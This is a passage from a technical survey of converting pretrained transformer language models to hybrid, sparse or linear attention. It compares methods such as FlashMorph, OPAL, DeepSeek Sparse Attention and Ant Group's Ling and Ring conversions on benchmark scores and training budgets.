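where L_align measures how far the mixed model's hidden states are from the original's. The second term pushes every gate towards 0, so a gate stays high only where softmax attention is hard to replace. All other weights are frozen, so a 28-layer model has just 28 numbers to learn. The training texts are long documents with hidden passkeys, and the alignment loss counts only the positions where the model has to repeat a passkey. At the end, the layers with the highest gates keep softmax attention.

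FlashMorph needs far fewer tokens than the earlier methods to choose layers in Qwen3-1.7B, not counting the training that follows. PostNAS trains one large network that contains several options for each layer, then searches it.

| Selection method | Tokens | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| PostNAS | 50 billion | 2,561 |
| KL-guided | 20 billion | 1,072 |
| HALO | 234 million | 15.4 |
| FlashMorph | 20 million | 2.1 |

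Which layers are converted hardly affects scores on short common-sense tests. When Lan, Zheng and colleagues converted Qwen3-0.6B with four selection methods and three kinds of recurrent layer, all twelve hybrids averaged between 52.4 and 53.7 on these tests, and the original averaged 53.1. On three tests that require finding information in a document, the hybrids ranged from 51.1 to 62.1, while the original scored 68.9. The selection method FlashMorph came first with each kind of recurrent layer at this model size.

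FlashMorph's lead was less consistent on longer texts. At 1.7 billion parameters and 256,000 tokens, its hybrid scored 73.2 on the hardest of three hidden-number tests, against 52.8 for HALO and 27.8 for evenly spaced layers. At 0.6 billion parameters and the same length, HALO outscored FlashMorph on the two harder tests. The original models scored zero beyond 64,000 tokens, so a hybrid can work on longer texts than its teacher could. This is partly due to a different way of encoding positions, which Lan, Zheng and colleagues took from HypeNet.

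Retrieval scores also depend heavily on the test. In these experiments, a hybrid built from Qwen3-1.7B, with layers chosen by HALO, found 99.8% of the numbers in the easiest test at 32,000 tokens. When Raje and colleagues tested the released HypeNet model, built from the same Qwen3-1.7B, it found 73% of single numbers at that length and 18% when the text contained several numbers under different names.

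#### Selecting with the actual hybrid

FlashMorph scores layers under conditions that differ from those in the finished model. A gate of 0.5 mixes the two branches equally, but each layer of the final hybrid has only one. Each layer also receives the original model's hidden states during scoring, so errors can't build up from layer to layer. The weights are frozen, so they can't adapt to the change as they will in later training.

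FlashMorph2, the method in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, removes both mismatches. It scores each layer, adds random noise to the scores and keeps softmax attention in exactly as many of the highest-scoring layers as the budget allows. It then runs that hybrid from start to finish and uses the distillation loss to update the scores and the weights together. Once the scores have settled, the researchers discard the updated weights and train the chosen hybrid from the aligned starting point, which makes the comparison with other selection methods fair.

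Averaged over two model sizes and three kinds of recurrent layer, FlashMorph2 scored 65.7 on RULER and FlashMorph 63.3. FlashMorph2 used about twice as much compute, at most 3.6 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Its two changes, adaptable weights and real hybrids in place of FlashMorph's mixed layers, work only in combination. On Qwen3-1.7B with Gated DeltaNet, FlashMorph2 scored 74.5 and FlashMorph 73.1. With only adaptable weights, the method put all seven softmax layers among the last eight and the score fell to 44.9. With only real hybrids, it scored 69.6.

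The same model scored 67.5 with evenly spaced layers, so choosing the layers well added about seven points, slightly more than the six FlashMorph2 gained by keeping 14 layers instead of seven. Good selection helps when memory is tight, but the model still scored 13 points below its teacher.

#### Keeping heads, or converting for one task

Only some of a layer's attention heads may matter for retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, find these heads with an artificial key-value lookup test, keep them, and replace the rest with SSM heads. They report accuracy comparable to that of earlier hybrids while using far fewer attention heads, and they could also shrink the SSM's state with limited loss. Their lookup test may miss heads needed for other kinds of retrieval, such as finding one fact in order to look up another. A few SSM heads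 also affected retrieval.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distill-then-Replace*, choose which layers to convert for a single task. After aligning a recurrent replacement for every layer, they swap in the one that gives the best validation score, then repeat until the score falls below a limit. They don't retrain the model after the swaps. In 132 of 162 combinations of model, task and recurrent layer, the best hybrid did about as well as the original or better. But these hybrids usually had few converted layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they had one to three converted layers out of 28 or 32, which saves very little memory. The result shows that most models have a few layers that a recurrent layer can replace for a given task, but it is weak evidence about the effect of converting three quarters of the layers.

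In image classification, *ET* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) converted models without any gradient training and lost at most 0.39 percentage points of accuracy, but those models don't have to recall long texts or write long answers.

### What theory says about hybrids

Some tasks may need more softmax layers than a hybrid has. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of L lookups in which each result determines the next lookup. An everyday example would be finding a person's employer in a document, then the employer's town, then that town's mayor. The model has to produce the answer in a single forward pass, without writing down intermediate results.

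Earlier work had shown that L + 1 softmax layers are enough to follow a chain of L lookups, even if the heads are small. Ye and colleagues prove that L − 1 softmax layers are not enough, even if each is followed by 2^(3L²) linear attention layers. For example, three softmax layers can follow a chain of two lookups, but one softmax layer followed by 4,096 linear layers can't. The proof covers every linear attention layer that can be written as a recurrence, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

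The theorem has a condition that keeps it from applying to real models. It holds when

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

with H heads of size d, p bits per number and n tokens of text. For L = 2 the exponent is 1/1024. A model with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers has H · d · p = 65,536, so the text would need at least 2^16,384 tokens. Ye and colleagues themselves say that the practical meaning needs checking. Their paper also cites a proof that a one-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes out the intermediate steps, as reasoning models do.

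Even so, the hybrids show the kind of weakness the theorem suggests. One RULER task asks a model to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a long text. The original Qwen3-1.7B scores 95.7 on it, and the hybrid that FlashMorph2 built with Gated DeltaNet scores 58.8. For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores are 95.3 and 18.7. The losses were much smaller on RULER's hidden-number tasks, which test simple lookup, at 15 points for the larger hybrid and 18 for the smaller one. Training may be part of the cause, since none of these hybrids was trained on such chains.

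### Training on the student's own text

On-policy distillation deals with the errors that build up during long answers. The student writes the text, and the teacher scores every token of it. In On-Policy Attention Linearization (OPAL), Raje and colleagues add this to the usual recipe. They converted Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, a model already trained to reason, keeping every fourth softmax layer and replacing the others with Gated DeltaNet. Training has three stages:

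1. They align each new layer with the one it replaces, on 100 million tokens.
2. They distil the whole model on fixed text, first on 600 million tokens in pieces of 4,000, then on 300 million in pieces of 32,000. The remaining softmax layers learn at a tenth of the new layers' rate.
3. They distil on 2 billion tokens that the student writes itself, with the same learning rate for all layers.

In the third stage, the student receives a prompt and writes a continuation of H tokens. The frozen teacher then reads the continuation and gives its own probabilities for every position. The student minimises the reverse KL divergence,

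L = (1/H) Σ_t Σ_w p_S(w | c_t) · log [ p_S(w | c_t) / p_T(w | c_t) ]

where c_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written before position t. If the student has made a mistake, c_t contains it, and the teacher's probabilities show how to go on from there. The loss is also largest when the student favours a token that the teacher finds very unlikely, which is often how an answer goes wrong.

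A freshly converted student soon diverges from its teacher, so long continuations would at first take a lot of compute and be mostly useless. Training therefore starts with continuations of H = 512 tokens. When the loss improves by less than 2% over 30 steps, H doubles, up to a limit of 32,000. Once H reaches about 1,000, Raje and colleagues add retrieval tasks with texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. They later switch to harder mathematics problems.

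The teacher is the original model rather than a stronger one, since the aim is only to recover what the conversion destroyed. The whole procedure takes 3 billion tokens, compared with 9 and 11 billion for the two Zebra-Llama models, and uses no reinforcement learning or separate training on example answers. But the token count understates the compute required. The student generates two thirds of the tokens one at a time, and the teacher then processes them, so each on-policy token takes more compute than a token of stored text.

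To test whether training on the student's own text matters, Raje and colleagues continued training the same second-stage Qwen3-4B hybrid on three kinds of text. The table gives the scores after 400 million tokens.

| Text used for training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the student | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| Written by the teacher | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Taken from the dataset | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |

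Training on the teacher's text gives no better AIME results than training on ordinary text, so good solutions alone don't teach the student to keep its own reasoning on track. The comparison between on-policy and off-policy training also seems to change the loss, because OPAL uses the forward KL for off-policy distillation. The loss could account for some of the gap, but a twofold difference on the AIME is hard to explain by the loss alone. The controls stop at a fifth of OPAL's final on-policy budget, so they don't show where off-policy training would level off.

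The effect seen with Gated DeltaNet also appears with Mamba-3, a newer SSM. A version of Qwen3-4B with Mamba-3 layers scored 91.0 on MATH-500 and 50.0 on AIME 2024 after a billion on-policy tokens.

### What OPAL recovers and what it loses

After the full 2 billion on-policy tokens, both hybrids find nearly all the hidden numbers and have recovered most of their mathematical ability. An AIME problem counts as solved "within 8 tries" if any of eight answers is right.

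| Test | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, average | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 83.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 | 65.7 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, one try | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2024, within 8 tries | 86.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, one try | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
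| Mathematics, average | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |
| Short tests, average | 68.6 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 58.0 |

On average the hybrids keep 83% and 93% of their teachers' mathematics scores, but they lose more on the hardest problems, keeping only 63% and 70% on AIME 2025 with one try. AIME scores were still rising at the end of training, while MATH-500 scores had levelled off much earlier, so a longer run might recover more. The AIME results are also somewhat unstable. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 35.0 instead of 40.4 for the converted Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, with the same on-policy budget.

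Raje and colleagues also point out that OPAL's mathematics average is more than three times that of the best earlier conversion, Zebra-Llama-8B, which averages 21.6. Most of that difference comes from the teachers, since Zebra-Llama's teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, averages only 36.0. HypeNet-5B is a closer comparison because it also comes from Qwen3-4B. It averages 6.4, although its developers didn't train it for the long reasoning mode that OPAL uses.

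The perfect retrieval score should be read with some caution, because OPAL trains the students on artificial retrieval tasks of the same lengths as the test. Raje and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test questions, but the students had still learned this type of task. Finding a number among repetitive filler sentences is also easier than finding a relevant clause in a contract. The tests stop at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length at which the memory saving was measured. When several numbers were hidden under different names in 32,000 tokens, the converted MiMo found 83.8% of them and the original found 92.8%, so recall wasn't fully recovered even at this length.

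OPAL also made the models worse at the short tests on which earlier conversions do well. The converted Qwen3-4B lost 13 points on MMLU and 10 on HellaSwag, where the fully recurrent conversions had lost at most 2.5. HypeNet-5B, from the same teacher, averages 64.8 on the six tests, while OPAL's version averages 59.6. Raje and colleagues accept this as a trade-off in favour of long contexts. The on-policy prompts were mostly mathematics, retrieval and a small set of general instructions, so the model may have become worse at handling ordinary prose. If so, more varied prompts could help.

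OPAL makes the simplest choice and keeps evenly spaced layers. Nobody seems to have combined its training with FlashMorph2's layer selection, and FlashMorph2's hybrids did not use on-policy distillation. FlashMorph2 is on-policy only in the sense that it evaluates real hybrids while choosing layers.

### Spending more tokens instead

Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, recovered reasoning by training for much longer. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid went through several rounds of continued pre-training on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, then training on worked solutions and on following instructions. Their 8- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids match or exceed the original transformers on reasoning tests and generate text up to 2.3 times faster. According to Raje and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model keeps softmax attention in half of its layers, so its cache can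 shrink by at most half.

The two papers describe the amount of training very differently. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that Priming uses less than 0.5% of the original model's pre-training tokens. Raje and colleagues put the amount at 150 billion tokens and compare it with the 160 billion that the Chinchilla rule gives for an 8-billion-parameter model. That rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute.

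If Priming's 150 billion tokens are under 0.5% of the original training budget, the original model must have trained on more than 30 trillion, nearly 200 times the Chinchilla amount of 160 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. Developers now routinely train small models far past that amount because small models are cheap to run. An 8-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on only 160 billion tokens would be much weaker than the models that Priming starts from. Priming uses a small share of the original's training tokens, but that is still enough to have pre-trained a complete model in 2022, and 50 times as many as OPAL uses.

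The comparison doesn't show that on-policy distillation is 50 times more efficient, because no experiment gives both methods the same model, layers and budget. Priming keeps twice the share of softmax layers and is meant to match the original model, while OPAL loses part of the score on hard mathematics and common sense.

*Priming* also provides most of the evidence at larger sizes. OPAL's two models have 4.0 and 7.6 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues tested the quality of their hybrids only at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, although they timed layer selection on models of up to 8 billion. At 32 billion, continued pre-training, the longer route, has worked, but on-policy distillation, the shorter one, has not been tested.

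## Changing the attention of very large models by continued pre-training

The largest conversions come from companies that change the attention of their own models. They still have the original training data and have enough compute to train on hundreds of billions of extra tokens, so they mostly don't use a teacher model. They change the attention layers and continue ordinary next-token training. The replacements they chose also damage a model less than a fully recurrent layer does.

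### Sharing keys and values between heads

Google researchers used this approach in 2023 for a fairly small change. In standard multi-head attention, every query head has its own key head and value head, and the KV cache stores all of them. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key head and one value head. With H query heads in G groups, the cache shrinks by a factor of H/G. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, converted existing T5 models to this design by averaging the old key matrices within each group g,

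W_K^(g) = (G/H) Σ_h W_K^(h), summed over the heads h in group g

and doing the same with the value matrices. They then continued pre-training on the original data for 5% of the original number of steps, an idea they took from sparse upcycling.

The largest model, T5-XXL, averaged 47.2 on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks and took 1.51 seconds per example. With eight groups, it averaged 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds. With a single key and value head for all queries, it took 0.24 seconds, but the average fell to 46.6. The eight-group version worked reasonably well before the extra training, and training for 10% of the original steps was little better than training for 5%.

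Ainslie and colleagues lacked the compute to train a grouped-query T5-XXL from scratch, so they couldn't tell how close the converted model came to what the new design can do. Developers now rarely need this conversion because they usually build shared keys and values into a model from the start. Later conversions go further and try to reduce how much a model reads or stores as the text grows.

### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

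The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the attention of a much larger model in 2025. Its DeepSeek-V3.2 started from the base checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1, and according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the only architectural difference between the two is DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). In sparse attention, the model compares each new token with only some of the earlier tokens.

A small added component, the lightning indexer, makes the selection. It gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

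I_(t,s) = Σ_j w_(t,j) · ReLU(q_(t,j) · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. The indexer computes the query q_(t,j) and the weight w_(t,j) from the current token and the key k_s from the earlier one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention over them. At position 100,000, the most compute-intensive part of the layer therefore reads about one token in 49.

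The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the text length. Each comparison takes much less computation than in the main attention because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers. DSA doesn't shrink the KV cache, since a later token might select any earlier one, and the indexer's own keys add to the storage. Unlike linear attention, DSA keeps every token and reduces only computation, so it harms recall much less.

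DeepSeek trained the indexer first. During this warm-up the model kept reading all earlier tokens, and every weight outside the indexer stayed frozen. For each token t, the researchers summed the existing attention weights over all heads and rescaled them to add up to one. The result, p_(t,s), is the share of its attention that token t gives to token s. The indexer learned to predict these shares by minimising

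L_index = Σ_t Σ_s p_(t,s) · log [ p_(t,s) / softmax(I_t)_s ]

This is the KL loss used in distillation, with the model's own attention as the teacher. The warm-up took 1,000 steps, each on 16 texts of 131,072 tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens in total.

DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps of 480 such texts each, 943.7 billion tokens in total. The main model learned from the next-token loss, and the indexer learned only from L_index, now computed over the selected tokens. The indexer needs its own loss because a small change in a score usually leaves the same 2,048 tokens selected, so the next-token loss can't show which way to move the score. The learning rate was 7.3 × 10^-6, less than a hundredth of the warm-up rate. Goldstein and colleagues also used a low rate to protect copied weights.

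The conversion has an unusually good starting point because, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the selection includes every token and the converted layer computes the same result as the old one. On longer texts, the selection drops only the tokens that the indexer predicts will matter least.

DeepSeek first released the converted model as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with the same post-training as V3.1, so the two are easy to compare. Their ratings on ChatbotArena, where people vote between anonymous answers, were close on 10 November 2025. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the converted model scored four points higher than V3.1. DeepSeek found no substantial loss on its own tests with short and long contexts.

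However, V3.2-Exp had also trained on almost a trillion more tokens than V3.1, and DeepSeek didn't report what V3.1 would have scored after the same extra training. The extra data could have made up for a small drop in scores caused by the new attention.

### GLM-5's much smaller budget

Zhipu AI's GLM-5 provides evidence that DeepSeek didn't need most of those tokens. The model is an MoE with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. *GLM-5* (2026) describes pre-training it on 28.5 trillion tokens with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values, and then adding DSA. The indexer warm-up used 1,000 steps of 14 texts with 202,752 tokens each, or about 2.8 billion tokens. The sparse stage used 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's budget and 0.07% of GLM-5's earlier training.

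They compared the base model before and after the change on four tests with 128,000-token texts:

| Test | Before (MLA) | After (DSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about hidden facts | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Several values hidden under one key | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | 66.3 | 63.0 |

Some scores rose and others fell, so the average alone understates the uncertainty. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the drop on HotpotQA is noise or a real weakness in combining facts from different places. When the team fine-tuned both versions on the same example answers, the training loss and test results were about equal. The extra training used only 20 billion tokens, too few to hide much damage from the new attention, so this is a cleaner test than DeepSeek's.

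The GLM-5 team added DSA only after pre-training had finished, so it can't have saved compute during pre-training, although the introduction to *GLM-5* credits it with making it possible to scale to 744 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. DSA saved compute later, in post-training and in serving the model. *GLM-5* reports that it cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. This is much less than the reduction in the number of tokens read, probably in part because the indexer still scores every token.

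### Sliding windows and linear attention at the same laboratory

The GLM-5 team also tested other kinds of attention on GLM-9B, an older 40-layer model. Each variant kept full attention in half of the layers. Two variants used sliding-window attention, in which a token sees only the last 4,096 tokens, in the other half. One placed it in every second layer, and the other in layers chosen by a search. Without further training, placing it in every second layer lowered the model's score on RULER at 128,000 tokens from 75.3 to 6.5, while the searched layout still scored 54.0. Raje and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a shorter window. The difference between the two layouts again suggests that the choice of layers matters most when training can't make up for the loss.

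The team then trained each variant on 190 billion tokens, in texts of 64,000 tokens. Two further variants used linear attention in half of the layers, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with SimpleGDN. SimpleGDN leaves out Gated DeltaNet's gates and convolution and uses only the old query, key and value matrices. The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens.

| Attention in half of the layers | RULER | RepoQA (finding code) | HELMET-ICL (learning from examples in the text) |
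|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original) | 75.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Sliding window, every second layer | 44.9 | 39.3 | 63.5 |
| Sliding window, searched layers | 69.6 | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 | 74.8 |
| SimpleGDN | 67.0 | 58.5 | 81.8 |

SimpleGDN beat Gated DeltaNet on all three. Zhou and colleagues had found that badly set gates hold back a converted layer at first, and removing the gates also avoids that problem. The searched windows scored best on RULER but lost more than 14 points on RepoQA. Every variant lost at least five points on RULER and seven on RepoQA, even after far more training than GLM-5 got with DSA. The original model didn't get the 190 billion extra tokens of training, so the change in attention could have lowered scores by more than these differences.

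DSA comes close to lossless after training, at least on RULER, but it is not "lossless by construction", as its developers claim. The layer ignores every token outside its selection, so a bad selection loses information. When the developers tested it on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4 after the indexer warm-up alone, although it barely changed on short texts. After 150 billion tokens of joint training, the gap was 0.35 points, and the model scored slightly higher than the original at 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The comparison with the other methods also uses two different original models, but that probably does not explain the difference between a loss of 0.35 points and one of 5.7 or more.

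### Ant Group's move to linear attention

Ant Group took the riskier route of replacing most of the attention layers in its models with linear attention. Its Ling models are MoEs, and its Ring models are versions of them trained for reasoning. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the Ling 2.0 models, which have from tens of billions to one trillion parameters and use grouped-query softmax attention.

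Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, converted the two smaller Ling 2.0 base models, each already trained on 20 trillion tokens. Ring-mini-linear-2.0 has 16 billion parameters and four linear layers for each softmax layer. Ring-flash-linear-2.0 has 104 billion parameters and seven linear layers for each softmax layer, so only four of its 32 layers keep softmax attention. The linear layers use Lightning Attention, whose state shrinks by a fixed factor at each token:

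S_t = λ S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T

Each head has its own λ, so some heads forget quickly and others slowly. The model was sensitive to these values, and its training loss fell by about 0.04 when they were spaced by a power law instead of linearly. Like RetNet's layer, Lightning Attention can't overwrite a stored value.

Linear attention needs as many key and value heads as query heads, but the old models shared four key and value heads among 16 or 32 query heads. Han and colleagues therefore copied the shared matrices to every head, which undoes the grouping that Ainslie and colleagues introduced. The new gates and normalisation layers started from random weights.

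They then trained the smaller model on another 600 billion tokens of the original corpus and the larger on 1 trillion, in texts of 4,000 tokens. The converted models then went through the same later stages as the originals, with texts growing to 128,000 tokens and more reasoning data. By the end, the base models had recovered more than 98% of the originals' scores in most categories. They remained somewhat weaker in reasoning and professional knowledge, and Han and colleagues suspect that the extra training made them forget some of it.

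After post-training, the larger model was nearly level with its softmax predecessor:

| Test | Ring-flash-2.0 (softmax) | Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | Ring-mini-2.0 (softmax) | Ring-mini-linear-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 87.0 | 86.5 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.8 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 59.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.3 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 65.7 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 83.9 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 83.2 |

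The larger converted model scored lower than its predecessor on 13 of the 17 tests, never by more than 1.1 points, and higher on four. The smaller one lost more on several tests. Both hybrids produced text more than twice as fast as their predecessors at a length of 64,000 tokens. None of the 17 tests requires finding something in a very long document, although Han and colleagues note that linear attention does worse at retrieval. They rely on other work for the claim that a few softmax layers fix this. The smaller hybrids in the previous section lost much of their recall on RULER, so the high scores on reasoning tests don't show how much these models lost in long documents.

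#### Ling and Ring 2.5 and 2.6

In February 2026 Ant Group applied the same idea to a trillion-parameter model, releasing Ling-2.5-1T and a reasoning counterpart, Ring-2.5-1T. According to BestHub's *Ling‑2.5‑1T*, a secondary account, the model has seven Lightning Attention layers for each softmax layer, and the remaining softmax layers switched from grouped queries to MLA. Active parameters rose from 51 billion to 63 billion.

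Most of this increase probably comes from attention rather than from more experts. The trillion-parameter model has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers. At a ratio of one to seven, 70 layers are linear, and each needs full-size key and value matrices, or 2 · 8,192² ≈ 134 million weights. Over 70 layers that is about 9.4 billion, and the old shared matrices supplied only a small part of it. If each linear layer also has a gate matrix of the same size, the gates add another 4.7 billion. Before subtracting the old matrices, the total is somewhat more than the 12 billion observed.

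The converted model also trained on 9 trillion further tokens, far more than it would need just to adjust to the new attention. The smaller Ling 2.0 base models had trained on 20 trillion tokens, and if the trillion-parameter one did too, its total rose to 29 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, the additional training took about 3,400 zettaFLOPs, more than Google used to train PaLM from start to finish.

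*Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 generation. "Instead of training from scratch", the team upgraded the Ling 2.0 base by "architectural migration pre-training" followed by large-scale post-training. Ant Ling, the company's developer site, describes the change as incremental training on the Ling 2.0 architecture. The smaller Ling-2.6-flash also has seven linear layers for each MLA layer. Both the flash model and the trillion-parameter one were trained on about 9.6 trillion tokens during migration, continued pre-training and the stage that extends the context to 256,000 tokens. This figure must exclude the training of the Ling 2.0 base, which took 20 trillion.

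Li and colleagues report that Ling-2.6 is more capable and more efficient than Ling 2.0. However, Ling-2.6 has a different attention mechanism, was trained on almost 50% more tokens, and uses new post-training methods meant to shorten its answers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture change. The Ring-linear models give a better estimate, because Han and colleagues kept the corpus and most of the later training the same.

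### Matching the old model and improving on it

Some of the training tokens in a conversion bring the new model back to the old model's level. Any beyond that improve it further, as they would have improved the old model. Reports often give only the total, so the table separates the two amounts as far as the published figures allow.

| Converted model | Earlier training | Tokens to match the original | Further tokens to improve it |
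|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, grouped queries | all of T5's pre-training | 5% of the original steps | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek-V3.1 base | at most 946 billion | none reported separately |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | about 23 billion (0.08%) | none |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | 20 trillion | 600 billion (3%) | none, apart from the original's own later stages |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 20 trillion | 1 trillion (5%) | none, apart from the original's own later stages |
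| Ling-2.5-1T | probably 20 trillion | perhaps 1 trillion | perhaps 8 trillion |

The last row is an estimate. Ring-flash-linear has the same mixture of linear and softmax layers as the trillion-parameter model, and it needed a trillion tokens to get close to its original. If the trillion-parameter model needed about as many, the conversion took only a ninth of its 9 trillion tokens. The model could have needed more, since its remaining softmax layers also changed to MLA. Ant Group had reason to train on the rest anyway, because more data improves a model whatever attention it uses.

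The amount of training needed to match the original model also depends on what counts as a match. GLM-5's team relied mainly on four long-text tests and one round of fine-tuning, while Han and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 2% in most categories. Adopting sparse attention appears to take much less training than adopting linear attention, but this is based on a handful of models at three companies, and each team chose how much to train without reporting how quality varied with that amount.

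### Which flagships had new attention from the start

Several large models released in 2026 use linear or sparse attention, and most of the evidence suggests that they weren't converted from older models. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pre-training the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and the larger V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Nearly all layers alternate between two attention designs. One merges every four neighbouring cache entries into one, then uses an indexer to select among the merged entries, as in DSA. The other merges every 128 entries into one and reads all the merged entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's, a reduction that DSA alone can't provide.

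DeepSeek changed much else at the same time, including the connections between layers, the optimiser and the size of the model. Once a company needs a new pre-training run for such reasons, it can add the new attention at little extra cost. V4's training still included a step like the conversion of V3.2. V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens, about 3% of its training. DeepSeek then briefly warmed up the indexer and switched on the selection when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length. In V3.2, it had made the same switch after pre-training ended. V4-Pro kept full attention for longer than V4-Flash.

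Companies lose little by switching attention late. Han and colleagues note that linear attention becomes clearly faster only beyond about 8,000 tokens, while most pre-training uses texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Even though GLM-5 was a new model of a new size, its developers pre-trained it with MLA before adding DSA.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 layers and full MLA in 24, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, presents it as a new architecture that also has a new kind of connection between layers. Notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe a four-stage pre-training run, with texts growing from 8,000 to a million tokens. This strongly suggests that the model was trained from scratch.

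The evidence on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is weaker. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists it, along with Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Kimi K3, as a model whose mix of attention layers was fixed by its pre-training run. That description fits training from scratch, but it comes from outside Alibaba and doesn't strictly rule out a run that began from older weights.

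It is harder to tell whether two newer models were converted from older ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network of 40 layers split into an encoder and a decoder of 20 each, whereas V4-Flash had 43 in a single stack. DeepSeek could not have copied the old weights directly into this design layer by layer, but it could have reused some of them. Ant Group released base versions of Ling-3.0 in August 2026, along with checkpoints from their pre-training. A converted model would have such checkpoints too, so they don't show whether Ant Group converted an older model again or trained a new one from scratch.

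### Where the converted models stood

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was four months old, and that a variant using more computation per answer matched Google's new Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning. The conversion explains little of this, since V3.2-Exp only matched V3.1. The improvement came mainly from post-training, on which DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much as on pre-training. More efficient attention may still have helped indirectly, because DeepSeek names the computation needed for long texts as an obstacle to effective post-training.

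In February 2026, GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Its developers reported that it was the first open-weight model to reach that score. They judged it comparable, on average over eight benchmarks, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were already two to three months old. Since DSA was meant to leave GLM-5's quality unchanged, these results reflect its 28.5 trillion tokens of pre-training and extensive reinforcement learning.

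The models with their own pre-training runs were not clearly closer to the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. But in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer put Kimi K3 well ahead of the next open model, GLM-5.2, which scored 51.1.

Ant Group's converted flagship scored much lower. Enterprise DNA's *Ling-2.6-1T* (2026), a directory entry from July, lists it at 26.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, about half of GLM-5's score five months earlier, although the index may have changed since then. Ling-2.6-1T is built to answer quickly without long reasoning, which lowers its score on the harder tests, so some of the gap has nothing to do with its attention. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well a migrated model could do with the same post-training as GLM-5.

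## Targets that share few or none of the transformer's weights

The conversions so far changed layers inside a transformer, but the new model still reads tokens and predicts the next one. Developers have also turned transformers into models that fill in many tokens at once, and into models that read raw bytes instead of tokens. Both kinds keep most of the trained weights. In the most extreme case, a student model starts from random weights and learns only from the old model's outputs.

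### From next-token models to diffusion models

A next-token model generates one token per pass through the network, while a diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several passes, often more than one per pass. A diffusion model can have the same layers as an ordinary transformer, so a developer can copy every weight.

The attention rule changes, however. In a next-token model, a token can't read what follows it. A diffusion model relaxes this restriction, and in the simplest design the attention sums run over the whole text. The loss changes too. The developer masks random tokens and trains the model to restore them by minimising

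L = −(1/t) Σ_n log p(x_n | x̃), summed over the masked positions n

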